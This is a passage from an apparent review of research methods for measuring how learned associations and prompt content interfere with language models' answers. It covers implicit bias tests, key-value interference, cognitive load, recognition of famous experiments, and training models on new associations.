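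If a model refuses more often under one rule, excluding refusals can distort the result, because the remaining answers may come from easier questions. But this cannot explain Claude's reversal in the gender tests, where it refused only 13 of 1,920 questions.

### Why a model may reason for longer

Lee and Lai interpret the extra tokens as a sign of greater effort when a rule contradicts a learned association. The model might first produce "career" for "Steve", then recheck its answer because the rule requires "family". But a model could also write more because it discusses whether the task is fair, or because safety training has made it respond cautiously to certain topics, whatever the rule.

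All five models used more tokens under the incongruent rule in the flower and insect test. This is the best evidence for conflict between the rule and a learned association, because concern about fairness is unlikely to explain a result about insects. But a rule that links flowers with unpleasant things is also odd, and a model may reread an odd instruction even if no particular association interferes. Testing a rule that is equally odd but contradicts no association, such as sorting flowers as "metal" and insects as "glass", would help to separate the effect of oddness from the effect of conflict.

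The race tests involve something besides conflict. Even under the congruent rule, o3-mini averaged 330 reasoning tokens on European and African American names, compared with 64 on flowers and insects, although both tests used the same pleasant and unpleasant words. The congruent rule creates no conflict, so the fivefold difference suggests that the topic itself lengthened the reasoning. Caution about the topic could also account for part of the 192 extra tokens under the incongruent rule.

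Claude's reasoning suggests that it was deliberating about fairness. It discussed the task's relevance to bias in 88 percent of cases, compared with less than 4 percent for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. If Claude treated repeating a stereotype as more objectionable than contradicting one, it would discuss the task more under the congruent rule. But it mentioned "IAT", the test's usual abbreviation, 1,231 times under the incongruent rule and 441 times under the congruent one. Recognising the test therefore did not simply make its reasoning longer, and the cause of the reversal remains unclear.

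Models tend to reason longer about harder questions. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31 percent longer and the models used 51 to 306 percent more tokens. The correlation between response time and token count was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 for averages over each combination of slurs.

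Token counts averaged over many answers can show which kinds of question are harder for a model, but not why. In Davidson's experiment, the difficulty came from a close comparison between two posts, and no rule contradicted an association.

### Changing the model's first guess

One way to test the conflict explanation is to change which answer the model is likely to give at first. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, did this with letter-counting questions. They first measured a model's immediate guess by making it answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They also tested the model on logic and mathematics problems. In the main results, the model's reasoning was 21 to 43 percent longer when its immediate guesses were further from the answer it reached after reasoning.

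Harder questions might produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning, so Dang and colleagues tried to change the guesses by training the model. For 500 questions on which its guesses were close to its final answers, they trained it on statements of a wrong answer to each one. Its reasoning on those questions then averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on wrong statements about other questions. For 500 questions with poor guesses, they trained it on the correct answers. This cut its reasoning to 412 tokens, compared with 601 after training on correct statements about other questions.

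The training on other questions controls for the general effects of extra training, and letter counting doesn't involve fairness. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a conflict between an expected answer and a reasoned one can lengthen reasoning.

Dang and colleagues also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model's reasoning had reached a first answer. This shortened the reasoning that normally followed by 31 to 53 percent, with little loss of accuracy on the simpler tasks and some gains on the harder ones. They argue that returning to the question revives the first guess. That may be right, but without the question the model also can't check its work against what was asked.

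The same interventions could improve Lee and Lai's test. Deleting the rule and the name after the first answer would show how much of the extra reasoning depends on rereading them. It would not separate conflict from concern about fairness, since both could return when the model rereads the prompt. It would be more informative to train a model on text that links one invented group with careers and another with families, then ask it to follow the opposite rule. Safety training would be less likely to affect its responses about invented groups, and giving the same rule to a copy without the new association would show how many tokens the unusual rule adds by itself.

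### Do association scores predict decisions?

An association matters more if it affects what a model does outside the test. Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task to match each word list. In one, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. The decisions fitted 19 of the 21 stereotypes more often than expected by chance, though the bias was weaker than when the models assigned words. The models refused about 20 percent of the decision prompts and none of the word lists.

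To link the two scores, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68. For example, if the chance of such a decision were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be 73 percent at a score of 1.

This correlation may overstate how well associations predict decisions. GPT-4's word assignments were already in the text when it made the decision, so it may have stayed consistent with what it had just written. For example, a model that has put "Ben" after "management" may pick Ben for the management workshop to match. To test this, a researcher could supply the word assignments, randomly making some stereotypical and others not. If the decisions followed the supplied assignments, the correlation would be weak evidence of associations in the weights.

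The decision task also uses much the same concepts as the word list, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, so its results are easy to predict from the association scores. Larger models had higher association scores, but the bias in their decisions was unrelated to size. Ranking models by association score might therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat real applicants.

GPT-4 was less biased when it was asked about one person at a time than when it had to assign one subject to a woman and the other to a man. Asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the humanities. Having to divide the subjects between a woman and a man makes a small preference like this much more visible.

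### The effect of reasoning

Many current models can reason before they answer, and this can change their scores considerably. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-assignment test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
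| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result. The Claude result is easier to interpret because Apsel and Jones changed only the reasoning setting. The weights stayed the same, so only the association's effect on the answer can have changed. A low score from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that training never created the association or later removed it.

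Apsel and Jones also tested words that seem neutral but usually appear near positive or negative words. "Restore" often occurs near words like "peace", and "cause" near words like "damage". Reasoning did not reliably change the scores for these words in any of the models. If reasoning weakened the influence of associations in general, these scores should have fallen too. More likely, reasoning lets some models recognise a social stereotype and apply what they have learned about avoiding it.

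### The effect of alignment training

*Alignment training* is further training that aims to make a model helpful and keep it from producing harmful answers. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B with and without this training. When they asked directly whether the word "black" was related to negative things, alignment training cut the share of biased answers from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But when the model had to pair "black" and "white" with positive and negative words, the share of biased pairings rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. Random pairing would give 50 percent.

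When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model gave biased pairings only 38.5 percent of the time, which is below chance. The names made the racial meaning clear. Sun and colleagues suggest that when the prompt did not mention race, the model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial bias had no effect.

They tested this explanation in the smaller Llama 3 8B by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Making the racial meaning more prominent reduced the bias, which would be surprising if the model had already been treating the words as racial.

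Some of the pairings may come from a link between dark colours and bad things, which is common in English, rather than between Black people and bad things. The skin-tone stereotype in Apsel and Jones's study, which used words such as "dark" and "light", is a similar case, and reasoning had almost no effect on it. To find out which association is responsible, researchers could add colour words with no racial meaning, such as "grey" and "silver", and compare the results with those for names.

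## Ruling out interference that does not come from training

A prompt can create a competing answer by itself. If a conversation contains "The meeting is at 3" and later "The meeting is now at 5", a model may answer "3", although nothing in its training text linked that meeting with 3 o'clock. This error looks the same as one caused by a learned association. A model may also do badly because it has misinterpreted the task, because the prompt contains too much other material, or because its training text included descriptions of the test.

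### Old values that compete with new ones

Psychologists speak of *proactive interference* when old items disrupt memory for new ones, and of *retroactive interference* when new items disrupt memory for old ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference in language models with long lists of entries. Each entry names a category, called the *key*, and gives it a *value*. The keys keep coming back with new values, and the model must report the last value of each. Here is a short example with two keys:

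- visual art: Braque
- tools: plunger
- visual art: Pollock
- tools: ruler
- visual art: seascape
- tools: hammer

The correct answers are "seascape" and "hammer". If the model answers "Pollock" for visual art, an old value has intruded.

The full test had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, in random order except that no key appeared twice in a row. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per key, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect scores. At 400 values per key, the large models were still fairly accurate, but all except one of the medium-sized models had dropped to 0 percent. When there were few old values, most wrong answers came from entries just before the last one. With more old values, the errors came from further back, and eventually many were words that weren't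 in the list.

Adding old values also makes the list longer, which could lower accuracy for other reasons. Wang and Sun therefore kept the list the same and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost 100 percent accurate for two keys and less than 5 percent accurate for all 46. Neither the list's length nor the number of old values per key can explain that drop, because both stayed the same. Accuracy may have fallen simply because the model had to give 46 answers instead of two.

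Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, controlled for prompt length more directly, by adding unrelated lines so that the length stayed the same as the number of old values changed. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the key had only one value and became less accurate as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right key.

Newer models can answer correctly despite many more old values. With 256 of them, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues had to use much harder material to make recent models fail. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. A length limit cut off nine of Opus's other responses. Both models got all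 40 right when the prompt gave the current state directly. A model has to work through these logs step by step, so some of the errors may come from following the operations incorrectly rather than from interference by old values.

### Why the prompt is the source of the competition

Wang and Sun chose the values at random, so "Pollock" was as likely to be the current value as an old one. Training may have linked "visual art" more strongly with "Pollock" than with "seascape", but over many lists this link would help the model as often as it hurt it, so it can't explain why models so often gave old values. A researcher can check this for a single pair by swapping the two entries. If the model wrongly gives the older value in both versions, the order in the prompt is responsible. If it favours "Pollock" in both, a learned association is more likely.

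The pairings are not completely arbitrary, because each value belongs to its category. This might make the values of one key easier to confuse with each other. Invented keys with random numbers, such as "dax: 417", would remove this possibility. The model would still use what it learned in training to look up a value in a list, but training would not have linked those particular items.

A simple model by Guo and colleagues shows how old values can win without any help from training. Suppose that a language model gives each value in the list a score and copies one of them, with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If the current value scores *a* nats more than each of *k* old values, then:

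P(current value) = 1 / (1 + *k* × *e*^(−*a*))

With a lead of 3 nats, the model picks the current value 95 percent of the time when there is one old value, 50 percent when there are 20 and 17 percent when there are 100. The old values don't get stronger individually, but enough of them together outweigh the current one. In the middle of the formula's range, this percentage falls almost linearly with the logarithm of *k*, much like the decline that Wang and Sun found. Real models have many layers and may not work this way, but the formula shows that a large effect doesn't require a learned preference for any old value.

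### Proactive and retroactive interference compared

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar lists and asked for both the last value of a key, which tests proactive interference, and the first value, which tests retroactive interference. Both questions used the same lists, so differences in the lists' content can't explain a difference in the results.

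With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94 percent whether models were asked for the first value or the last. With 300, it was 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the last. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188 points. All 39 models scored higher when asked for the first value than for the last, by 69.5 points on average. This average gap was about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the gaps across models (*d* = 1.73). The gaps ranged from 8 points for Claude 4.5 Opus to 164 for OpenAI's o1.

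The errors also differed. These figures include another 15 models that completed only part of the test:

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Gave another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Other | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Chattaraj and Raj interpret this as two processes. In one, models lose access to the first value, and in the other, earlier values displace the last one. The table is weak evidence for this because both main types of error are common in both columns. Their better evidence is that model size explained 49 percent of the variation in scores for the first value and only 6 percent for the last. But they acknowledge that a single process with two bottlenecks could produce the same results.

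The order of statements in a prompt can therefore affect how much interference a researcher finds. Order may matter little in a short redefinition prompt, since the gap between the two questions was tiny with three values per key, but it could matter a lot in a long conversation with many corrections.

### Misunderstanding the task

A model that has misunderstood the instructions should make errors that would be correct answers to a different task, and it should make them even when there is no competing association. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, looked for this pattern in the *n-back task*, in which people see one letter at a time and say whether it matches the letter *n* steps earlier. An earlier study had concluded from GPT-3.5's low scores that the model's working memory could hold about three items, much like a person's.

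Hu and Lewis asked models to name the earlier letter and to judge whether the current letter matched it. This matters because only 8 of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model could get 67 percent of the judgements right by always answering "different". Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9 percent of the time in the 2-back task. Despite detailed instructions and a worked example with 24 letters, it nearly always named the letter one step back in the 2-back task, which would have been the right answer in the 1-back task.

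Poor memory could also make a model fall back on the most recent letter. To test this, Hu and Lewis gave the model practice sequences of only four letters and corrected its mistakes. After ten rounds, it still had not got two in a row right. Four letters require little memory, so misunderstanding is the better explanation for this model.

Gemma 2 27B made a different kind of error. It began with the correct 2-back task but gradually drifted towards 1-back answers, which became more common about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis filled in the first few answers with 1-back responses, the model gave more 1-back responses afterwards. A model that starts with the correct task may therefore stop following it after a few errors, which could also happen in a long list of coloured words.

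The best control is to check whether each answer would be correct under the most likely misreading of the task. In the list test, a model might treat "current value" as meaning the original value. It should then keep giving the first value, but Qwen2.5-7B never did this in the tests that Guo and colleagues checked. When there were four old values, 92 of the model's 113 old-value errors gave the most recent one. Wang and Sun prompted models to state where the answer would be. The models correctly identified the end of the list, but this didn't make them more accurate.

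Clearer instructions can also help rule out misunderstanding. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) used 30 versions of the prompt for each task. In one task, models had to sort cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning, and some prompts explained a strategy for finding the new rule. The models still scored well below the 70 to 80 percent typical of people, so a lack of hints was probably not the main problem.

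### Extra load

Prompts can also be hard to process for reasons unrelated to any competing answer. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) measured this by changing the presentation of a problem but not the problem itself. It tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion weights on mathematics problems, chains of events and analogies.

In one experiment, the model had to do a second task while solving mathematics problems or analogies. Counting a keyword lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 88.3 to 82.2 percent, and doing extra arithmetic lowered it to 85.1 percent. Remembering three words made no real difference to mathematics but lowered accuracy on the analogies from 45.0 to 38.5 percent. Accuracy on mathematics fell much further, from 89.5 to 55.1 percent, when Gupta and colleagues mixed the steps of the problem with those of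 other problems in the prompt, although the prompt contained the same statements in a different order.

If load is the only cause of an effect, unrelated material should lower accuracy about as much as material that suggests the distractor. The wrong answers should also vary, rather than mostly being the distractor. A suitable control replaces the competing material with unrelated material of the same length and difficulty. The bland words in Wang's redefinition test serve a similar purpose.

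In practice, load and competition can be hard to separate. Gupta and colleagues found that, in the analogies, extra problems did more harm when they resembled the target and suggested a different rule. Resemblance made no difference in the chains of events, where the names in the question showed which chain to use.

Unrelated text can also lower the score of a correct answer directly. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured this with the *logit*, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. In one example, they put a sentence before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin":

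| Text placed before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |

The longer sentence about computers caused nearly as large a drop as the false statement about Munich, although it doesn't suggest another capital. A researcher who tested only the false statement might have attributed the whole drop to competition from "Munich".

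The log-probability margin equals the target's logit minus the distractor's, so it stays the same if the sentence about computers lowers the logits of "Berlin" and "Munich" by the same amount. If the sentence lowers the logit of "Berlin" more, the margin falls even though no learned association is competing. The table gives figures only for "Berlin", so it doesn't show which of these happens. Measuring the margin after an unrelated sentence is safer than assuming that the effect cancels out.

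### Recognising a famous test

Language models' training data includes descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers give them. A model that recognises a Stroop test might make the errors that people are known to make, or it might make fewer errors than it otherwise would. Its knowledge of the test comes from training, but that knowledge is different from a learned association between test items, such as "doctor" and "hospital".

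Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted Asch's conformity experiment for language models. In the original, people judge the length of a line after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Some of Bose's prompts named the experiment, while others called it a routine group task. The problem was either the textbook one with lines or an invented one with strings of symbols. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83.3 percent of trials with lines and 39.2 percent with symbols.

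The other models almost never followed the group, even when the prompt named the experiment. But when Bose also described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2 percent of the line trials but only 3.8 percent of the symbol trials. This suggests that much of the effect depended on familiar material. However, the symbols were also somewhat harder for the Llama models, so the two versions differed in more than familiarity.

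If a model shows an effect because it recognises the test, the effect should be larger when the prompt names the test or uses well-known material. Varying both, as Bose did, checks for this. But the word "conformity" in a prompt may also work as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the task a wrong label but has not yet tried this. If a model behaves as the wrong label suggests, it is following the label rather than recognising the task.

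A model may recognize a test even when the prompt leaves out its name, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when shown a picture of a Stroop test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could recall items from well-known psychological questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) found that most models gave inconsistent answers when an equivalent story about trolleys in the sky replaced the usual wording of the trolley problem.

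In *CogGym* (2026), though, recognising a published experiment did not seem to affect how closely models' answers matched human data. Models saw the experiments' materials and had to name the paper. Open-weight models gave the exact title 0.11 percent of the time and proprietary models 3.26 percent. But this is a strict test of recognition, since a model can recognise a Stroop task without remembering the title of any paper.

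### A two-by-two design

A researcher can control for several of these explanations at once by comparing a trained association with an arbitrary one, with and without conflict. In the four prompts below, the target is always "forest" and the distractor is always "hospital":

| | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trained association | doctor: hospital; class: forest. What is the current value of "class"? | doctor: hospital; doctor: forest. What is the current value of "doctor"? |
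| Arbitrary association | piano: hospital; class: forest. What is the current value of "class"? | piano: hospital; piano: forest. What is the current value of "piano"? |

Both conflict prompts contain an old value that competes with the new one, but only "doctor" also has a strong link with "hospital" from training. Each prompt mentions "forest" and "hospital" once, in the same order, so a general tendency to copy words should have a similar effect in all four prompts.

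Suppose the margins of "forest" over "hospital" are as follows. These numbers are hypothetical and in nats:

| | No conflict | Conflict | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained association | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Arbitrary association | 9.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

The *interaction* is the difference between the two interference scores:

interaction = (9.0 − 4.0) − (9.2 − 6.2) = 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 nats

The result for the arbitrary association suggests that the prompt alone causes about 3 nats of interference. A trained association could explain the other 2 nats, which cut the odds in favour of "forest" by a further factor of about 7. Without the second row, a researcher might have attributed all 5 nats to training.

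If only the prompt caused interference, both rows would show about 3 nats and the interaction would be close to zero. The same would be true if the model misunderstood "current value" in the same way for both words. Extra load or recognition of the test would also cancel out if it affected both rows equally. The subtraction assumes that the sources of interference add in nats, which may not be exactly true.

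"Doctor" may also be harder to reassign than "piano" for some reason other than its trained association with "hospital". To test this, a second set of prompts can replace "hospital" with "music", so that "piano" has the trained association and "doctor" the arbitrary one. If "doctor" showed 5 nats of interference and "piano" 3 in both sets, the interaction would be 5 − 3 = +2 in the first set and 3 − 5 = −2 in the second, averaging zero. If the trained associations were responsible, the interaction would be positive in both sets.

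## Changing an association by training

The two-by-two design and the correlations with prior strength both rely on associations found in ordinary text, so other differences between the words could still affect the results.

A researcher who creates an association can choose it at random. Suppose training links the invented word "dax" with red in one copy of a model and with blue in another. The word has the same spelling, length and rarity in both copies, and only the color paired with it in the training text differs. If "dax" then interferes with different answers in the two copies, the training must have caused the difference.

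### Teaching people colour names for shapes

MacLeod and Dunbar's 1988 experiment took this approach by teaching people arbitrary colour names for four shapes. In the tests, people named either the shape or its ink, which could agree or conflict with the shape's name. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, describe how the results changed with practice:

| Practice | Effect of the shape on naming the ink | Effect of the ink on naming the shape |
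|---|---|---|
| 1 day (72 trials per shape) | None | Interference and facilitation |
| 5 days (504 trials) | Interference | Interference and facilitation |
| 20 days (2,520 trials) | Large interference, slight facilitation | Little or none |

After one day of training, people took more than 100 milliseconds longer to name a shape than a colour. After 20 days, they named shapes slightly faster than colours.

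The shapes and inks stayed the same throughout, so their appearance cannot explain the reversal. General practice at the task is a poor explanation too, because it usually reduces interference. In *Training on integrated versus separated Stroop tasks* (MacLeod, 1998), people practised naming the ink of ordinary colour words for 5 or 10 days, and interference from the words fell. In the shape experiment, interference from the shapes grew.

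Practice can also change what people pay attention to without giving them a new association. MacLeod suggests that this happened in Stroop's third experiment, where practice at naming inks briefly gave colour priority over words. A stored association should last longer. *Does a non practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time* (2023) reports that the skill of naming the shapes persisted after practice stopped. A researcher who trains a model on a new association could test whether it also persists after further training on unrelated text.

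### A network that learns to interfere

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to show how practice could produce these results. It has one pathway for ink colours and another for words. In each pathway, input units send activation to intermediate units, which send it on to two shared output units, "red" and "green". A unit multiplies each input by the strength of the connection, adds up the results and converts the total *x* into an activation between 0 and 1:

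activation = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Each training example gave the network a colour or a word, never both, and training adjusted the network's connections to reduce its errors. Words appeared ten times as often as colours, to reflect that people have more practice at reading than at naming colours.

Each intermediate unit also receives a constant input of about −4, which keeps it almost inactive. An instruction to name the ink cancels this input in the colour pathway but not in the word pathway. The ignored word still weakly activates its intermediate units. After training, the connection from the word RED to one of these units had a strength of 2.63, so the unit's total input was 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and its activation was 0.20. When the task was to read the word, the matching connection in the ignored colour pathway had a strength of only 2.20, giving an activation of 0.14. The later connections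 were also stronger in the word pathway. An ignored word therefore slowed the network's response much more than an ignored colour did.

To simulate the shape experiment, Cohen and colleagues added a third pathway and trained it on two shapes, with the same number of trials per shape as people had received. At first, colours interfered with naming shapes, but by the end of training, shapes interfered with naming colours.

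In this network, interference depends on the relative strength of the two pathways. The colour pathway is weaker than the word pathway but stronger than an untrained shape pathway. Interference in a language model may also depend on relative strength. If a newly trained association causes no errors, the model may have learned it well but have much stronger support for the required answer. This is another reason to measure log-probability margins.

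The network shows that differences in practice are enough to produce the reversal, but not that people's brains work this way. Cohen and colleagues set the effect of attention by hand, and had to add a second, slower route for naming shapes because the network was otherwise much slower than people early in training. MacLeod also objects that facilitation and interference come from the same mechanism in the network, but in the shape experiment practice changed interference greatly and facilitation very little. He suspects that apparent facilitation comes from people sometimes reading the word by accident, which gives the right answer on congruent trials. A training experiment should therefore compare incongruent items with neutral ones, because comparing them with congruent items would mix two effects that may respond differently to training.

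### Training a language model on a single text

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured how training on one new text changes a language model's answers to other questions. They call this effect priming, but the "prime" is a text the model was trained on earlier and does not appear in the prompt.

The Google DeepMind researchers used another model to write 1,320 short texts, each with one of 12 keywords at or near the end. The keywords were three colours, places, jobs and foods each, including "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true facts through fantastical stories to randomly shuffled words.

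Sun and colleagues trained models on one chosen text at a time, mixed in with ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each training step, for 20 to 40 steps in a row. They then tested the model and started again with the next text. They did this with versions of Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and Meta's Llama.

The test prompts had the same theme as the keyword but no other connection with the text. For a colour, they included "The color of the sand typically is". The score compares the keyword's probability before and after training:

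priming score = average over the test prompts of P(keyword, after training) / P(keyword, before training)

A score of 1 means no change on average. A score can be large even if the model rarely gives the keyword. If the keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand on one prompt, and from 1 to 2 percent on another, the ratios are 1,000 and 2, and the score is 501. Sun and colleagues therefore also had a model generate text, and found that the keyword appeared more often there too.

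One text about hurricanes ended with the statement that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. It wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". For some prompts, the new word replaced an answer the model had given with high confidence before the training.

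### Why surprising texts have larger effects

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, training usually caused priming. Above that level, it caused very little. The threshold was similar in all three model families. The pattern was already clear after a text had appeared three times in training, 20 steps apart.

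Sun and colleagues found a correlation between surprise and priming even among texts with the same keyword. Those texts shared their test prompts, so the keyword started from the same probabilities each time. Across different keywords, the correlation could be misleading, because a rare keyword has more room to become more probable.

Surprising texts may still differ from unsurprising ones in other ways, so Sun and colleagues tried to change how surprising the keyword was. They took the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword and had a model rewrite them to lead up to the keyword gradually. For example, where one text described a ripe banana as vermilion, the new version first described it as "a bright red-orange color", which made "vermilion" easier to predict. This "stepping-stone" method reduced priming by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in Gemma and Llama,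 and the models still learned the original text.

Some of this drop may be a statistical artefact, because texts chosen for their extreme scores would tend to score lower on a second run even without rewriting. However, Sun and colleagues also tried ordinary rewrites and, separately, adding descriptions of each text's consequences, and neither reduced priming as much. These comparisons support the idea that surprise affects priming.

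Sun and colleagues' second method changed the training updates instead of the text. It cancelled the largest 8 percent of the weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96 percent, with little effect on how well the model learned the text or predicted Wikipedia articles. This suggests that a model can keep what it learned from a text while losing most of the unwanted effect on other answers. The paper summarises the reductions from the two methods as 50 to 95 percent.

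Sun and colleagues do not know why surprising texts cause more priming. A model has to change more to learn a surprising text, and in PaLM 2 priming increased as the model learned the text, but this did not happen in Gemma or Llama. The relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker when they put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them.

### A specific association or a more common word?

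Training on the hurricane text could have had any of three effects:

1. It linked joy with vermilion, as the text stated.
2. It made "vermilion" more likely as an answer to any question about colour.
3. It made "vermilion" more likely everywhere.

Sun and colleagues tested the third possibility with prompts on unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs. The keyword became more probable after these prompts too, but much less than after prompts about its own theme. This is good evidence against a purely general increase. If training had added the same amount to the logit of "vermilion" in every context, the word's probability would have risen by about the same factor everywhere, as long as that probability remained small.

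The test does not distinguish between the first two possibilities. Sand and polluted water have nothing to do with joy, so the increase on those prompts points to a broad link between colour questions and "vermilion". The word "color" appears in both the hurricane text and the test prompts, so the model may simply have linked it with "vermilion", which followed it in the text. This association is learned, but it differs from the one the text describes.

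A researcher could measure how much training strengthened the link between joy and vermilion by comparing joy with another emotion. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of "vermilion" by 5 nats after "The color people associate with joy is" and by 4 nats after the same sentence about grief. The link with joy would then account for only 5 − 4 = 1 nat, and the other 4 would reflect a broader change. A researcher whose interference test used only the sentence about joy would mistakenly attribute all 5 nats to that link.

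### Varying how often an association appears

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked whether associations common in training can lead a model to a wrong answer when it has the information to get the right one. In their opening example, the model had to say which musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Clapton played with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. They suggest that the model's training text linked the record label more strongly with Clapton.

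Tong and colleagues' evidence about real people is correlational. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about pairs of scientists, then had it describe each scientist in its own words. The model mentioned a keyword from the question, such as an award, more often for the scientist whose profile contained it than for the other. But the gap was 34 percentage points for questions it had answered wrongly and 32 for those it had answered correctly, so a strong association does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. They argue that whether the model answers correctly depends on which answer the association favours and how much the rest of the question counts against that answer.

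They then controlled the associations by training three models, each with about 3 billion weights, on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Each person had 40 training sentences. Two linked the person to one institution, between 2 and 28 linked the person to another, depending on the dose, and the rest were about a neutral fact. The two institutions, B and F, swapped roles within each pair, so they appeared equally often overall. Unlike "vermilion", neither could gain an advantage just by being more common in the training text.

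The test prompt gave short biographies of both people and asked which of them matched a description. The description mentioned B or F, but both biographies contained that institution, so it was no help in choosing. Other facts determined the answer. Tong and colleagues measured how much more the model favoured the wrong person when the prompt mentioned the institution linked with that person instead of the one linked with the right person. The table shows this difference in nats per token of the person's name:

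| Model | 2 sentences for each link | 28 sentences for the stronger link |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

Tong and colleagues reloaded the original model for each dose and repeated the training three times with different random seeds. The effect increased with dose in all nine combinations of model and seed. This is strong evidence that how often a link appears in training can change a later preference, even when the link is irrelevant to the question.

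The evidence that frequency causes wrong answers is weaker. The experiment measured shifts in preference, not errors, and most were small. At the highest dose, the odds of the wrong name rose by a factor of about 1.07 per token in Llama and 1.76 in Ministral. Whether such a shift changes an answer depends on how strongly the other facts favour the right person. Tong and colleagues also trained only the last four layers of each model, so they did not recreate how a model learns associations from its original training text.

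### A proposed test with swapped pairings

Tong and colleagues reversed the associations within each pair of people. A stronger design, which none of these researchers has run, would reverse them between copies of the same model and test directly for interference.

The researcher trains two copies of an open-weight vision-language model on text about two invented words. In copy A's text, daxes are red and wugs are blue. Copy B's text is identical except that the colours are swapped. The researcher then shows both copies the same pictures of the words DAX and WUG in green letters and asks for the ink colour. The correct answer is always "green", and neither "red" nor "blue" appears in the pictures for the model to copy.

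Here are some hypothetical margins, in nats:

| Picture | Margin | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX in green | "green" over "red" | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| DAX in green | "green" over "blue" | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| WUG in green | "green" over "red" | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| WUG in green | "green" over "blue" | 4.3 | 6.3 |

In every row, the margin is 2 nats lower in the copy that learned to link the word with the competing colour, so the interference changes with the trained pairing. If training had only made "red" more likely in general, the margin over "red" would be lower in both copies and for both words. If copy B had only become worse at naming colours, its margins would be lower in all four rows. This would cancel out in the average, because B has the trained link in only two of them.

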